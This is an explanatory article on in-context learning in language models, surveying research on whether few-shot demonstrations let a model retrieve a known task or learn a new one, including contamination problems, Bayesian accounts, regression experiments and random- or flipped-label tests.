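# Task retrieval and task learning in in-context learning, and the substitution-cipher tests that try to separate them

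## In-context learning and the question of what the examples do

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to perform a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, while the model stays unchanged. For example, a user can enter three film reviews labeled positive or negative, add a fourth without a label, and get its label back. Researchers have studied this ability since 2020 but have not settled what the examples contribute. The examples may only help the model identify which task from its training the user wants, which is called task retrieval. Or the model may learn a new task from them, which is called task learning. One recent line of experiments tries to separate the two by rewriting the examples in a substitution cipher, a code that replaces words with other words according to a fixed key.

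### Tokens, weights and training

A language model handles text as tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the same word can correspond to different tokens. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) points out that in Llama 3.1, a model family from Meta, "is" is token 285 without a space in front and token 374 with one. Models also differ in how they split text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, puts the model's training text at about 12.5 trillion tokens, and at more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it compares.

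Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine how it computes these probabilities. During pre-training, a program feeds the model text from an enormous collection, called the corpus, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to improve that prediction slightly. The text isn't labeled with the tasks it contains, but a corpus drawn from the web includes translations, quizzes with answers, and reviews with star ratings, and a model learns many tasks by learning to predict such text well.

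Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers usually train it further on requests and suitable responses to produce an instruction-tuned model. This later stage uses far less text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) cites 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training for the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 45 billion tokens of post-training for the whole Olmo 3 family. Much of the research on in-context learning uses base models.

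### The layout of a few-shot prompt

A prompt for sorting film reviews might look like this:

```
Input: A warm, funny film with a great cast.
Output: positive
Input: Two hours I will never get back.
Output: negative
Input: The jokes land and the ending is lovely.
Output: positive
Input: A dull film, badly acted.
Output:
```

Each completed pair is a demonstration, and the last input, which has no output yet, is the query. This prompt has three demonstrations, so it is called 3-shot. It contains no instruction to classify sentiment, and Fang and colleagues use the same layout, without instructions, for their film and product reviews. The model continues the text after the final "Output:", and the correct continuation is "negative". This doesn't change the model's weights, so the demonstrations have no effect on a new prompt that omits them. Fine-tuning, the older way of fitting a model to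 a task, changes the weights and typically takes thousands of labelled examples.

The name in-context learning comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. OpenAI had already tried the method on an earlier model, which answered only 4% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions test set. GPT-3 answered 14.6% of them with no demonstrations and 29.9% with several. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, its score rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, enough for between 10 and 100 demonstrations on most tasks. Across the benchmarks, larger models often benefited more from demonstrations.

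Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. It scored 76.2% without demonstrations and 86.4% with several, laid out as sentences with a blank to fill. They explain that a model can tell only from the demonstrations that the answer must be exactly one word that ends the passage, since many longer continuations are also good English. If this explanation is right, the demonstrations showed GPT-3 the form of the answer and taught it nothing about stories. One demonstration was not enough to do this, and the score with one was 72.5%, lower than with none.

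### Two explanations of one right answer

Suppose the model completes the film prompt with "negative". It may have recognised the task. Opinions about films, each followed by "positive" or "negative", resemble a great deal of text in any web corpus, so if the model has already picked up sentiment classification, the examples only have to indicate that the prompt calls for it. Or the model may have learned the task from the examples, by comparing the inputs with the outputs, finding that praise goes with one word and complaint with the other, and applying that rule to the query. Both routes produce the same answer, so correct answers to prompts like this one, however many there are, don't show which route the model took.

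Brown and colleagues meant their terms to be neutral on whether the model learns a new task or recognises an old one, and they listed this ambiguity among the limitations of their work. They saw the possibilities as a spectrum, from demonstrations that look just like material in the training data to learning a skill from scratch. In between, the model recognises a known task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. They expected the answer to vary by task. They reasoned that translation must come from pre-training, while unscrambling words or using invented ones looked more like new learning. In one trial they defined "to screeg" as to swing a sword at something, and GPT-3 wrote a sentence in which two people "screeghed at each other". Even this example is hard to classify, because the word is new but using a newly defined word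 in a sentence is a familiar school exercise, and a web corpus surely contains examples of it.

The question is still open. A review by Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), *Context-Adaptive Inference*, describes the mechanisms of in-context learning as not fully understood. There is evidence that transformers, the network design behind current language models, can both retrieve known tasks and learn new ones. In numerical experiments reported in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), some circuits retrieved a process met in training and others generalised beyond the training set. For known processes, retrieval needed fewer examples to reach the same accuracy. If large language models behave similarly, retrieval would help most on familiar tasks, which are what most benchmarks contain.

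The difference between learning a task and retrieving one matters most to users when the demonstrations ask for something slightly unusual, because a model that has only recognised a familiar task may perform the familiar version instead of learning the one demonstrated. Yao and colleagues call the process opaque and its failures hard to predict, so a run of correct answers on ordinary inputs gives users little warning of these failures.

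### Why a new task is hard to find

The obvious way to tell task learning from task retrieval is to test the model on a task that its training data did not contain. If it succeeds, it must have learned the task from the prompt. However, it is hard to show that the training data did not contain the task.

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens and Motif 3 on 12.5 trillion, about forty times as many. Most developers do not let outsiders search their training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, whose developers release the weights, from open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code. Llama 3, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, is open-weight. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The average was about 41 out of 100, and training data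 was among the most opaque topics. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Some developers outside those 13 disclose more. The Olmo developers publish their corpus, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a model released with its data mixtures and a checkpoint from every major stage of training.

Having the training corpus does not settle the matter either. Brown and colleagues tried to remove data contamination (test material in the training data) before training GPT-3, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They therefore flagged every test item that shared a run of 13 words with the corpus and compared scores with and without the flagged items. The method flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, though most scores hardly changed. Many flags were false alarms.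 The method flagged over 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension sets, but in every case they inspected, the corpus contained the passage but not the questions and answers. However, 132 items from a set of pronoun puzzles were in the corpus, in a different format.

Matching strings of words also misses many training items that pose the same problem as a test item in other words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for these items, which they call semantic duplicates, in Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the corpus contained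 one that did this with different names and a different method. The 13-word check from the GPT-3 paper caught 6.09% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP ones, and no other single method did much better.

The same researchers found that training can improve a model's accuracy on a test item even when the training data contains no version of that item. They trained Olmo 3 further on rewordings of half the problems in MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Accuracy did not rise on a related test, but that comparison is weak because the model started near chance there. Finding a task that is new to a model is therefore difficult, since an item can be missing from the corpus in every wording and still be close to what the model was trained on.

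Earlier evidence had suggested the same thing. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues studied GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion weights. Its training corpus, the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each number occurs in it. They gave the model two demonstrations of multiplication and then a query such as 24 times 18. Its accuracy on products of 24 and products of 23 differed by more than 20 points. Overall accuracy was 35.9%, and the gap between the most frequent tenth of the numbers and the least frequent tenth was 77.6 points.

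In a second version of their experiment, Razeghi and colleagues replaced the word "times" with the symbol "#", so the model had to infer the operation from the demonstrations. This comes closer to a new task. Accuracy rose from 3.1% with two demonstrations to 11.0% with sixteen, while the gap between frequent and rare numbers grew from 14.1 to 39.6 points. The extra demonstrations therefore helped mainly on problems whose numbers were common in the corpus.

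These are correlations in a model that is small by present standards, and common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. One exception was converting decades to years, which only takes adding a zero. The model was nearly perfect on that task with as few as eight demonstrations and showed very little gap. Still, the results make it hard to treat a task as simply present in the training data or absent from it, because a prompt can leave the operation behind "#" unstated while the numbers on either side of it have occurred in the data millions of times.

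There is also no agreed definition of novelty. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) starts from the premise that in-context learning cannot work on tasks totally unrelated to those of pre-training. If that is right, any task a model can learn from a prompt has something in common with its corpus, and novelty is a matter of degree. Fang and colleagues see two ways to make novelty measurable. One is to search the corpus for approximate matches, which they consider brittle. The other is to rewrite a known task in an equivalent form that the corpus is very unlikely to contain, which they do with ciphers.

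### Substitution ciphers and bijections

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of a message with another letter according to a fixed key. The same can be done with whole words. Take a vocabulary of four and give each word a surrogate, the word that will stand in for it:

| Original word | Surrogate |
|---|---|
| film | great |
| cast | dull |
| great | cast |
| dull | film |

Under this key, "great film" becomes "cast great", and "dull cast" becomes "film dull". Anyone with the table can read it from right to left to recover the original. The words need not swap in pairs; here "film" becomes "great", but "great" becomes "cast". In the prompt above, the first review would become "A warm, funny great with a cast dull" and the query "A film great, badly acted". The correct verdicts would stay the same.

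The key is a bijection, so each word in the vocabulary has exactly one surrogate and serves as the surrogate for exactly one word. This makes the key reversible. If one row were changed so that "great" and "dull" both became "film", then "great cast" and "dull cast" would both become "film dull", and even a reader with the table could not tell the praise from the complaint. The key must also stay the same from the first demonstration to the query, so that a reader who works out what "film" stands for in one review can apply it to the next.

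Four words allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 bijections, nine of which leave no word in its own place. Twenty words allow more than two billion billion, and the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens. A key drawn at random from so many possibilities is almost certain to be absent from any corpus, so there is no need to search the corpus to check. This is true only of the key, because the cipher leaves the underlying task, telling a good review from a bad one, as familiar to the model as before.

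## What it means to retrieve a task and what it means to learn one

Sorting ciphered film reviews combines a familiar task with an unfamiliar key. Whether a model that sorts them correctly has retrieved a task or learned one depends on what "retrieve" and "learn" mean, and researchers define them in several ways. One definition is based on which information in the prompt affects the answer. Others treat the answer as calculated from probabilities over possible tasks. The definitions classify simple cases the same way but differ when a task is partly new.

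### Whether the pairing of inputs and labels matters

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, define retrieval, which they call task recognition, by the information it uses. A model that only recognises the task takes account of the inputs in the demonstrations and of the labels, but not of which label goes with which input. Formally, for a possible label y and k demonstrations:

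```
p(y | query, {(x1, y1), ..., (xk, yk)})  =  p(y | query, {x1, ..., xk}, {y1, ..., yk})
```

The model makes the same prediction whether it receives the demonstrations as pairs (left) or the inputs and labels as two separate collections (right). Swapping the first two labels in the 3-shot film prompt makes the warm, funny film "negative" and the two wasted hours "positive", but the prompt still contains the same three reviews, two "positive" labels and one "negative". Under pure retrieval, the swap therefore does not change the probability of "negative" for the dull, badly acted film. The reviews and the label words are enough to identify the task as sentiment classification, and the model then answers from its pre-trained prior, meaning how it would match such inputs to labels without any demonstrations.

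For Pan and colleagues, task learning means using the pairs to learn a mapping from inputs to labels that the model did not see in pre-training. Unlike retrieving a task, this requires correct pairing, and their experiments with random and abstract labels rely on that difference.

The equation gives a clear test for pure retrieval. If changing which output goes with which input changes the prediction, the model is using more than the separate inputs and outputs to recognise the task. But it may not have learned anything new. Suppose a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "cold" with "hot". Swapping the two outputs keeps the same set of words but changes the task from giving opposites to copying. A competent model would change its answers, although any web corpus contains plenty of examples of both tasks. This case falls between the two definitions, because the pairing matters but the mapping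 isn't new. It seems more natural to call it retrieval, since the pairs only identify a task the model could already do.

Pan and colleagues similarly concede, in the limitations of their paper, that a model might handle a new mapping by tracing it back to concepts from pre-training, and that this could count as an advanced form of recognition.

### Retrieval as a choice among known tasks

In the best-known theory of retrieval, the model does use the pairs. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject and one form. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading, and Xie and colleagues call this hidden property the document's concept.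 The model uses the same ability when it reads a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 rates "Polish" as the most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was".

They describe this as Bayesian inference. Each concept starts with a prior probability, which reflects how common it was in pre-training. The prior is multiplied by the probability of the prompt under that concept, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. These new values are the posterior probabilities, and they determine the prediction:

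```
p(output | prompt)  =  sum over concepts of  p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)
```

As demonstrations accumulate, the posterior concentrates on one concept, and the prediction becomes the one implied by that concept. This happens quickly because the evidence from successive demonstrations multiplies. If each demonstration is on average half as probable under a rival concept as under the right one, ten demonstrations reduce the rival's odds by a factor of 1,024.

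This is hard to prove because prompts do not look like ordinary documents. In a biography, "German" is followed by an occupation and hardly ever by "Mahatma Gandhi", so every jump from one demonstration to the next adds some misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction becomes the best possible one with unlimited demonstrations, as long as the evidence inside each demonstration outweighs the error from the jumps. They also prove that longer demonstrations help, because the inputs provide evidence as well as the labels do. This fits Pan and colleagues' idea that a model can recognise a task from its ingredients.

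How much a demonstration helps also depends on which other rules it excludes. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris. Both pairs fit "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so the answer for the USA could be Washington or New York. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out "name the capital". In a related experiment, they asked two Qwen3 models to name the sport associated with a country. The larger model was right 20% of the time with eight demonstrations that could fit several rules, and 60% of the time with eight that pointed to one rule. We would expect this if the model were choosing among known tasks, but any theory in which demonstrations convey a rule would also predict higher accuracy when the demonstrations are less ambiguous.

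The proof by Xie and colleagues assumes that the prompt's concept was among those in pre-training. To test what happens when it wasn't, they needed to know everything in the corpus, so they generated an artificial one with five concepts, 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Small transformers trained on it became more accurate as the prompt gained more and longer demonstrations. But in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new concepts, so these models could retrieve tasks but not learn new ones. Five concepts are very few, and later experiments found that the number of training tasks makes a great difference.

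*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes this calculation, for a finite list of memorised tasks, as looking up each task's prediction and combining the predictions, weighted by each task's posterior probability. It includes a proof that a transformer's internal states can support this calculation, but the proof doesn't show whether training produces it.

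### Re-weighting known tasks and shifting them

With only a finite list of fixed tasks, a model can retrieve a task but not learn a new one. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, allow for learning by treating pre-training tasks as members of groups, where the tasks in each group vary around a typical one. The tasks are linear functions with noisy outputs, so one can calculate exactly what the best predictor would do with a set of demonstrations.

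The demonstrations change that predictor in two ways. They re-weight the groups, raising the probability of those that fit, and they shift the centre of each group towards the function that the demonstrations follow. Lin and Lee call it task retrieval when re-weighting has the larger effect on the prediction. They call it task learning when shifting dominates, in which case the prediction depends almost entirely on the demonstrations.

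A small example shows how the two effects differ in speed. Suppose the training tasks were lines of the form y = w × x, plus noise with variance 1. Half the slopes w clustered around −1 and half around +1, with variance 0.25 within each cluster. A prompt gives k demonstrations at x = 1, and their outputs average 2.

At x = 1, outputs from either cluster have a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 around that cluster's centre. An output of 2 is 1 away from the centre of the +1 cluster and 3 away from the centre of the −1 cluster. After this one demonstration, the odds in favour of the +1 cluster are therefore exp((9 − 1) / (2 × 1.25)), or about 24.5 to 1, so its weight is about 0.96.

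The slope estimate within the +1 cluster moves more slowly. It averages the old centre and the new evidence, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The centre has a weight of 1/0.25 = 4 and each demonstration has a weight of 1, so the estimate after k demonstrations is (4 + 2k) / (4 + k). The model behaves as if it had already seen four demonstrations with an output of 1.

| Demonstrations (k) | Weight of the +1 cluster | Its slope estimate | Slope estimate if the variance within clusters is zero |
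|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 16 | above 0.9999 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

One demonstration is almost enough to identify which cluster applies, but it moves the slope only a fifth of the way from 1 to 2. It raises the predicted output for x = 1, averaged over both clusters, from 0 to about 1.14. Re-weighting alone would have raised it to 0.92. Most of the improvement from further demonstrations comes from shifting.

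In the last column, every task in the +1 cluster has a slope of exactly 1. The demonstrations still favour that cluster over the other, but the estimate stays at 1 even if a thousand demonstrations average 2. Nothing new is learned, because the prior contains only two tasks and neither has a slope of 2. Xie and colleagues describe this situation.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, found a similar division in a more general theory of mixed task types. Uncertainty about which type of task applies vanishes exponentially fast with a few demonstrations. The remaining error depends only on how difficult the task is.

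However, even the estimate of 1.8 comes from the prior. A slope of 2 lies two standard deviations above the centre of its cluster, and about 2% of the slopes in that cluster are at least as steep, so the training tasks made such slopes unlikely but didn't exclude them. Lin and Lee state that a model can learn an uncommon skill from enough demonstrations if its prior gives that skill some probability. One could call this retrieval from a continuous range of tasks. Their definition is still useful because it measures how far the demonstrations have moved the prediction away from what was typical in training, though it makes learning a matter of degree.

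Lin and Lee's theory also explains why a few demonstrations can make a model worse, as a single one did for GPT-3 on LAMBADA. They suggest that a few demonstrations can retrieve the wrong task, and that learning corrects the error as more are added. In one example, the prompt gave the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by the same question about a banana. GPT-3.5 retrieved question answering instead of translation, and replied in Korean that bananas are yellow.

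They saw a similar change in GPT-4. The demonstrations used a plus sign but followed an altered rule, so the model's usual way of adding gave wrong answers. The table shows the share of its answers that matched each version of addition.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary addition | Altered addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
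| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

The first two demonstrations mostly prompted GPT-4 to do ordinary addition, even though their answers were not ordinary sums. With eight demonstrations, it followed the altered rule on three quarters of the problems. A user who stopped at two would have concluded that the model could not learn the altered rule.

By the same reasoning, demonstrations with random labels should help at first, by identifying the task, and do harm once there are enough for the model to start fitting the labels. Earlier experiments with up to 32 demonstrations had not shown this harm. Lin and Lee used more demonstrations, with models that accept longer prompts, and the error rate rose. A model can therefore come close to satisfying Pan and colleagues' equation with a short prompt and violate it with a long one, so "retrieval" describes what a model does with a particular prompt, not a fixed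 property of the model.

The theory has limits, some of which Lin and Lee point out. It covers only linear functions and noise-free demonstrations, and it describes an ideal predictor with unlimited training data. GPT-4's answers follow the predicted pattern, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 carries out the calculation.

### Experiments in which every training task is known

Nobody has a list of the tasks in a web corpus, but researchers can list every task used to train a small transformer of their own. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, did this with linear functions of eight variables. Each task was a set of eight slopes drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The transformer saw up to 16 demonstrations of a task and predicted the output for each new input. The researchers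 varied the number of different tasks in training and tested the transformer on new sets of slopes.

They could calculate the best possible predictions under two assumptions. The first is that only the training tasks exist, in which case the best method is a weighted average of them. A task whose squared errors on the demonstrations add up to S gets a weight proportional to exp(−S / 2σ²), where σ² is the noise variance, 0.25. If one task's total error is one unit larger than another's, it therefore gets about a seventh of the other's weight. This is the zero-variance case of the worked example with a longer list of tasks.

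If the slopes could be any draw from the Gaussian, the best method is ridge regression, which fits slopes to the demonstrations while penalizing large slopes. In the one-variable example, with a prior variance of 1, it would estimate the slope as 2k / (k + 1) after k demonstrations, which is 1 after one demonstration and about 1.88 after 16. Comparing a transformer with both methods shows whether it treats a new task as one of the old ones or estimates new slopes from the demonstrations.

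With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the weighted average. It did as well as possible on the training tasks but poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, it moved from the weighted average towards ridge regression and became much better at new tasks. Raventós and colleagues also tested it on slopes halfway between those of two training tasks. It failed on these when trained on 32 tasks but did as well as ridge regression when trained on 32,768.

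More surprisingly, the effect of further training depended on the number of tasks. With fewer tasks, more training helped the transformer memorise them, as one would expect. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks the effect reversed, and more training on the same tasks brought the transformer closer to ridge regression. At 32,768 tasks the standard training run contained about 3,900 sequences per task, which was plenty for the transformer to specialise. Moving towards ridge regression also sacrificed some accuracy on the training tasks, the only ones it was optimised for.

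Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from Bayesian inference over the training tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe both behaviours as Bayesian with different priors. The memorising predictor's prior covers only the tasks seen in training, while the generalising predictor's covers the wider distribution that produced them. In one of their experiments, a model must predict the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. The memorising predictor compares those draws with the urns from training and averages the best matches. The generalising predictor counts the colours and adjusts slightly for small numbers.

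Their transformers moved between these two predictors as the number of tasks and the length of training changed. With an intermediate number of tasks, a transformer first generalised and later memorised. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which memorising predicts the training data better but is a more complex solution, so the transformer takes longer to reach it. This reconciles the results of Raventós and colleagues with those of Xie and colleagues, whose transformers had only five concepts to memorise.

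Researchers still dispute whether generalising is ever the final state. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied the same regression problem with kernel regression, which here predicts by comparing each entire new prompt with the training prompts, using a fixed measure of similarity. Because the measure is fixed, they could calculate what the method learns and in what order.

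They found three phases. The method first answers every prompt with the average of the training tasks. It then estimates the task from the demonstrations, and does well even on tasks it hasn't seen. Finally it memorises, and its estimates for new tasks move towards the nearest training task. Its error on the training tasks falls throughout, while its error on new tasks falls and then rises again. The theory predicted the last phase, but the kernel experiments stopped before reaching it. A related kind of network trained on more data did reach it.

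This order arises because the memorising solution is a sum of polynomial terms, and the kernel method learns the simple terms before the complicated ones. One early term multiplies each demonstration's output by its input, adds up the products and applies the total to the query. This is already close to ridge regression when there are many demonstrations, and it uses only the average and spread of the training tasks. Later terms encode finer irregularities that distinguish the actual list of tasks from a smooth Gaussian distribution, so on this account a model that generalises has learned only part of the memorising solution.

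So the number of tasks matters less than their arrangement, which Turnbull and Simon tested. For functions of three variables, they chose four training tasks spread evenly around zero. A network trained on these four solved new tasks almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after a billion samples. They also trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks, a number at which memorising normally begins. When they chose the tasks to remove an irregularity called kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur, the transformer kept generalising to the end of training. With 30% of the usual kurtosis, it memorised later than normal.

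This conflicts with part of the earlier account. Raventós and colleagues had considered whether their transformers were undertrained. They trained a smaller one for four times as long, and its threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, did not move. Below the threshold, the point in training when the transformer came closest to ridge regression followed a regular pattern as the number of tasks grew. Near the threshold, that pattern broke down, and the transformer did not make the predicted turn towards memorising. They concluded that the transformer learns differently above the threshold.

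The result is also compatible with a very long delay. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time before a transformer starts to memorise grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, so even a long run can end before memorisation begins. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* found that the waiting time grew so steeply that the researchers instead hypothesise a critical number of tasks, about 7,000 in their setting, beyond which the model never memorises. A finite run cannot show whether memorisation would start much later or never, so these experiments leave the question open.

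These experiments show that a transformer trained on a fixed list of tasks can solve tasks outside it. But the new tasks were similar to the old ones, since all of them were linear functions of eight variables and the transformer had trained only on such functions. It learned how to find a function's eight coefficients during training and got only their values from the prompt. The result is also hard to apply to language because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it's unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks and count them.

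### New tasks made of known parts

Language tasks are rarely as uniform as linear functions, and many new ones combine old ones in new ways. The simplest case is a known task in new notation. Tong and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model addition problems in which a multiplication sign stood for "plus". At first, each added demonstration greatly changed the probability of the correct answer, but the changes became smaller as demonstrations accumulated. When each demonstration used a different wrong sign, chosen at random, the probability kept jumping even after dozens of demonstrations.

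In their explanation, a single misleading sign does a fixed amount of harm, and the evidence from the demonstrations eventually outweighs it, but new misleading signs keep adding to the harm. The task is ordinary addition in both cases, so the model could retrieve it when the sign stayed the same, though it still had to work out from the prompt what the sign meant.

In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) made combining known tasks a separate hypothesis. The other two are that the model selects a task from a known list, or that it learns a task with a general algorithm acquired in pre-training. The researchers tested all three by having Meta's LLaMA2 models classify reviews and news articles.

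Li and colleagues tested whether models were just selecting a known task by replacing the labels with arbitrary tokens, which created a task that is very unlikely to occur in pre-training. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, scored near chance with few demonstrations, but its score rose above 80% as they added more. They conclude that the model was not just selecting a known task.

To test the general algorithm, they kept the labels unchanged and altered the inputs with a fixed function that made them unreadable. They argue that a general learner should find this version about as easy as the other. The model stayed near or below chance (41%), even when the demonstrations filled the prompt. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, reached around 50% after training on the same demonstrations.

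The evidence against selection is stronger than the evidence against learning. Logistic regression beat chance by only about nine points, so the altered task was hard to learn from so few examples. The two versions also differ in how much prior knowledge the model can use. When only the labels change, the model can still judge whether each review is favourable, and it needs the prompt only to learn which of the two classes each token stands for. When the inputs change, it can't use what it knows about the words. Its failure there rules out an algorithm that works equally well whatever the inputs mean, but not learning that depends on understanding them.

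To test for composition, Li and colleagues split the first task into two steps: classify the text, then translate the usual label into the arbitrary token. They tested the translation step separately with 500 random sets of tokens. The model tended to do better on the full task with the sets it translated more accurately, but the correlations were between 0.34 and 0.42, which account for only 12 to 18% of the variation. They would also appear if the model learned the full task in one piece and found some tokens easier to use as labels than others.

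Li and colleagues then suggested that the ability to translate into arbitrary tokens might also consist of familiar steps. Replacing a word with a synonym is a familiar task, and a chain of synonyms soon leads to words that seem unrelated. One chain led from "positive" to "tang", and another from "negative" to "or". The model learned such mappings with scores above 90%, and did worse as the chains became longer, as one would expect if it was composing the steps. But the hypothesis is hard to refute, because if enough small tasks count as known, a chain can be found for almost any mapping, and then nothing a model learns would count as new. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their formal definitions are incomplete and that they tested only one family of models.

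Other experiments show that models do not reliably combine known parts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, gave 12 open models prompts with invented operators. A star before two words meant "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them meant "swap the two words". With both operators, "rich humble" becomes "proud poor". The prompts demonstrated each operator alone and both together.

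More demonstrations of the full task helped, but more demonstrations of the separate operators generally made the models worse at the full task. The accuracy of one 13-billion-parameter Llama model fell by 7.5% when the number of demonstrations of each operator rose from 2 to 30. The models often carried out only one of the two operations, and they did so more often when the prompt contained more demonstrations of that operation. This looks like selection among the demonstrated tasks, with each demonstration making its own task more likely to be selected. The models did better when Liu and colleagues rewrote the single-operator demonstrations as steps of the full task and marked the other steps as missing, which made clear where each operation belonged.

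Tong and colleagues show why composition matters in the Bayesian theory. A posterior probability is the prior multiplied by the evidence and rescaled, so a task with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero after any number of demonstrations. A model that only selects among known tasks can therefore never select it. The model can still carry out the task one step at a time if every step is a known task and the demonstrations show the intermediate results. The chance of a wrong final answer is then at most the sum of the chances of error at each step, so one poorly known step can make the final answer unreliable.

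They illustrated this by training a small Llama model on six-digit addition and then giving it seven-digit problems. One plan broke these problems into operations the model had been trained on, and its confidence in the correct result stayed fairly steady from step to step. Another plan included seven-digit additions, which the model had not been trained on, and the model did worse with this plan than when it answered directly. The researchers supplied both plans, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can find a suitable plan from demonstrations alone.

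A composed task therefore counts as new or old depending on whether one considers the whole or the parts. The whole mapping was absent from pre-training, so by Pan and colleagues' definition a model that picks it up from the demonstration pairs has learned it, even if it retrieved every part. It is more informative to ask what the demonstrations had to supply. They must supply the meaning of each label when a review has arbitrary labels, and the entries of the key when it is written in a substitution cipher.

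## Tests that change the labels

Before ciphers, researchers tried to separate task retrieval from task learning by changing the labels in the demonstrations while leaving the inputs readable. Random labels break the link between inputs and labels, flipped labels reverse it, and abstract labels keep it but replace the label words with arbitrary symbols. This is what each change does to the 3-shot film prompt:

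| Review | Correct labels | Random labels (one possible draw) | Flipped labels | Abstract labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film with a great cast. | positive | negative | negative | 1 |
| Two hours I will never get back. | negative | negative | positive | 0 |
| The jokes land and the ending is lovely. | positive | positive | negative | 1 |
| *Answer to "A dull film, badly acted." that fits the demonstrations* | negative | none | positive | 0 |

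A model that only retrieves the task ignores how the examples pair reviews with labels, so it should answer "negative" whether the labels are correct, random or flipped. With abstract labels it should be right about half the time, since it can classify the last review as unfavourable but can't determine which number stands for that. A model that learns the mapping from the pairs should answer "positive" with flipped labels and "0" with abstract ones, and random labels should make it less accurate.

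### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known test with random labels in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but tested the two largest models on only six. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

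Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus, scores usually fell by 3 to 16 points. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which labels are possible and what format to follow. If learning means capturing the link between inputs and labels, they wrote, their results suggest that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt. But they accepted that adapting to the format and the range of labels is learning in a broader sense.

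Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the averages hid large differences between tasks. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J was about 80 points more accurate with correct labels than with all labels wrong. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each additional percentage point of incorrect labels. Random labels in a two-class task are wrong half the time, so this rate implies a loss of about 15 points.

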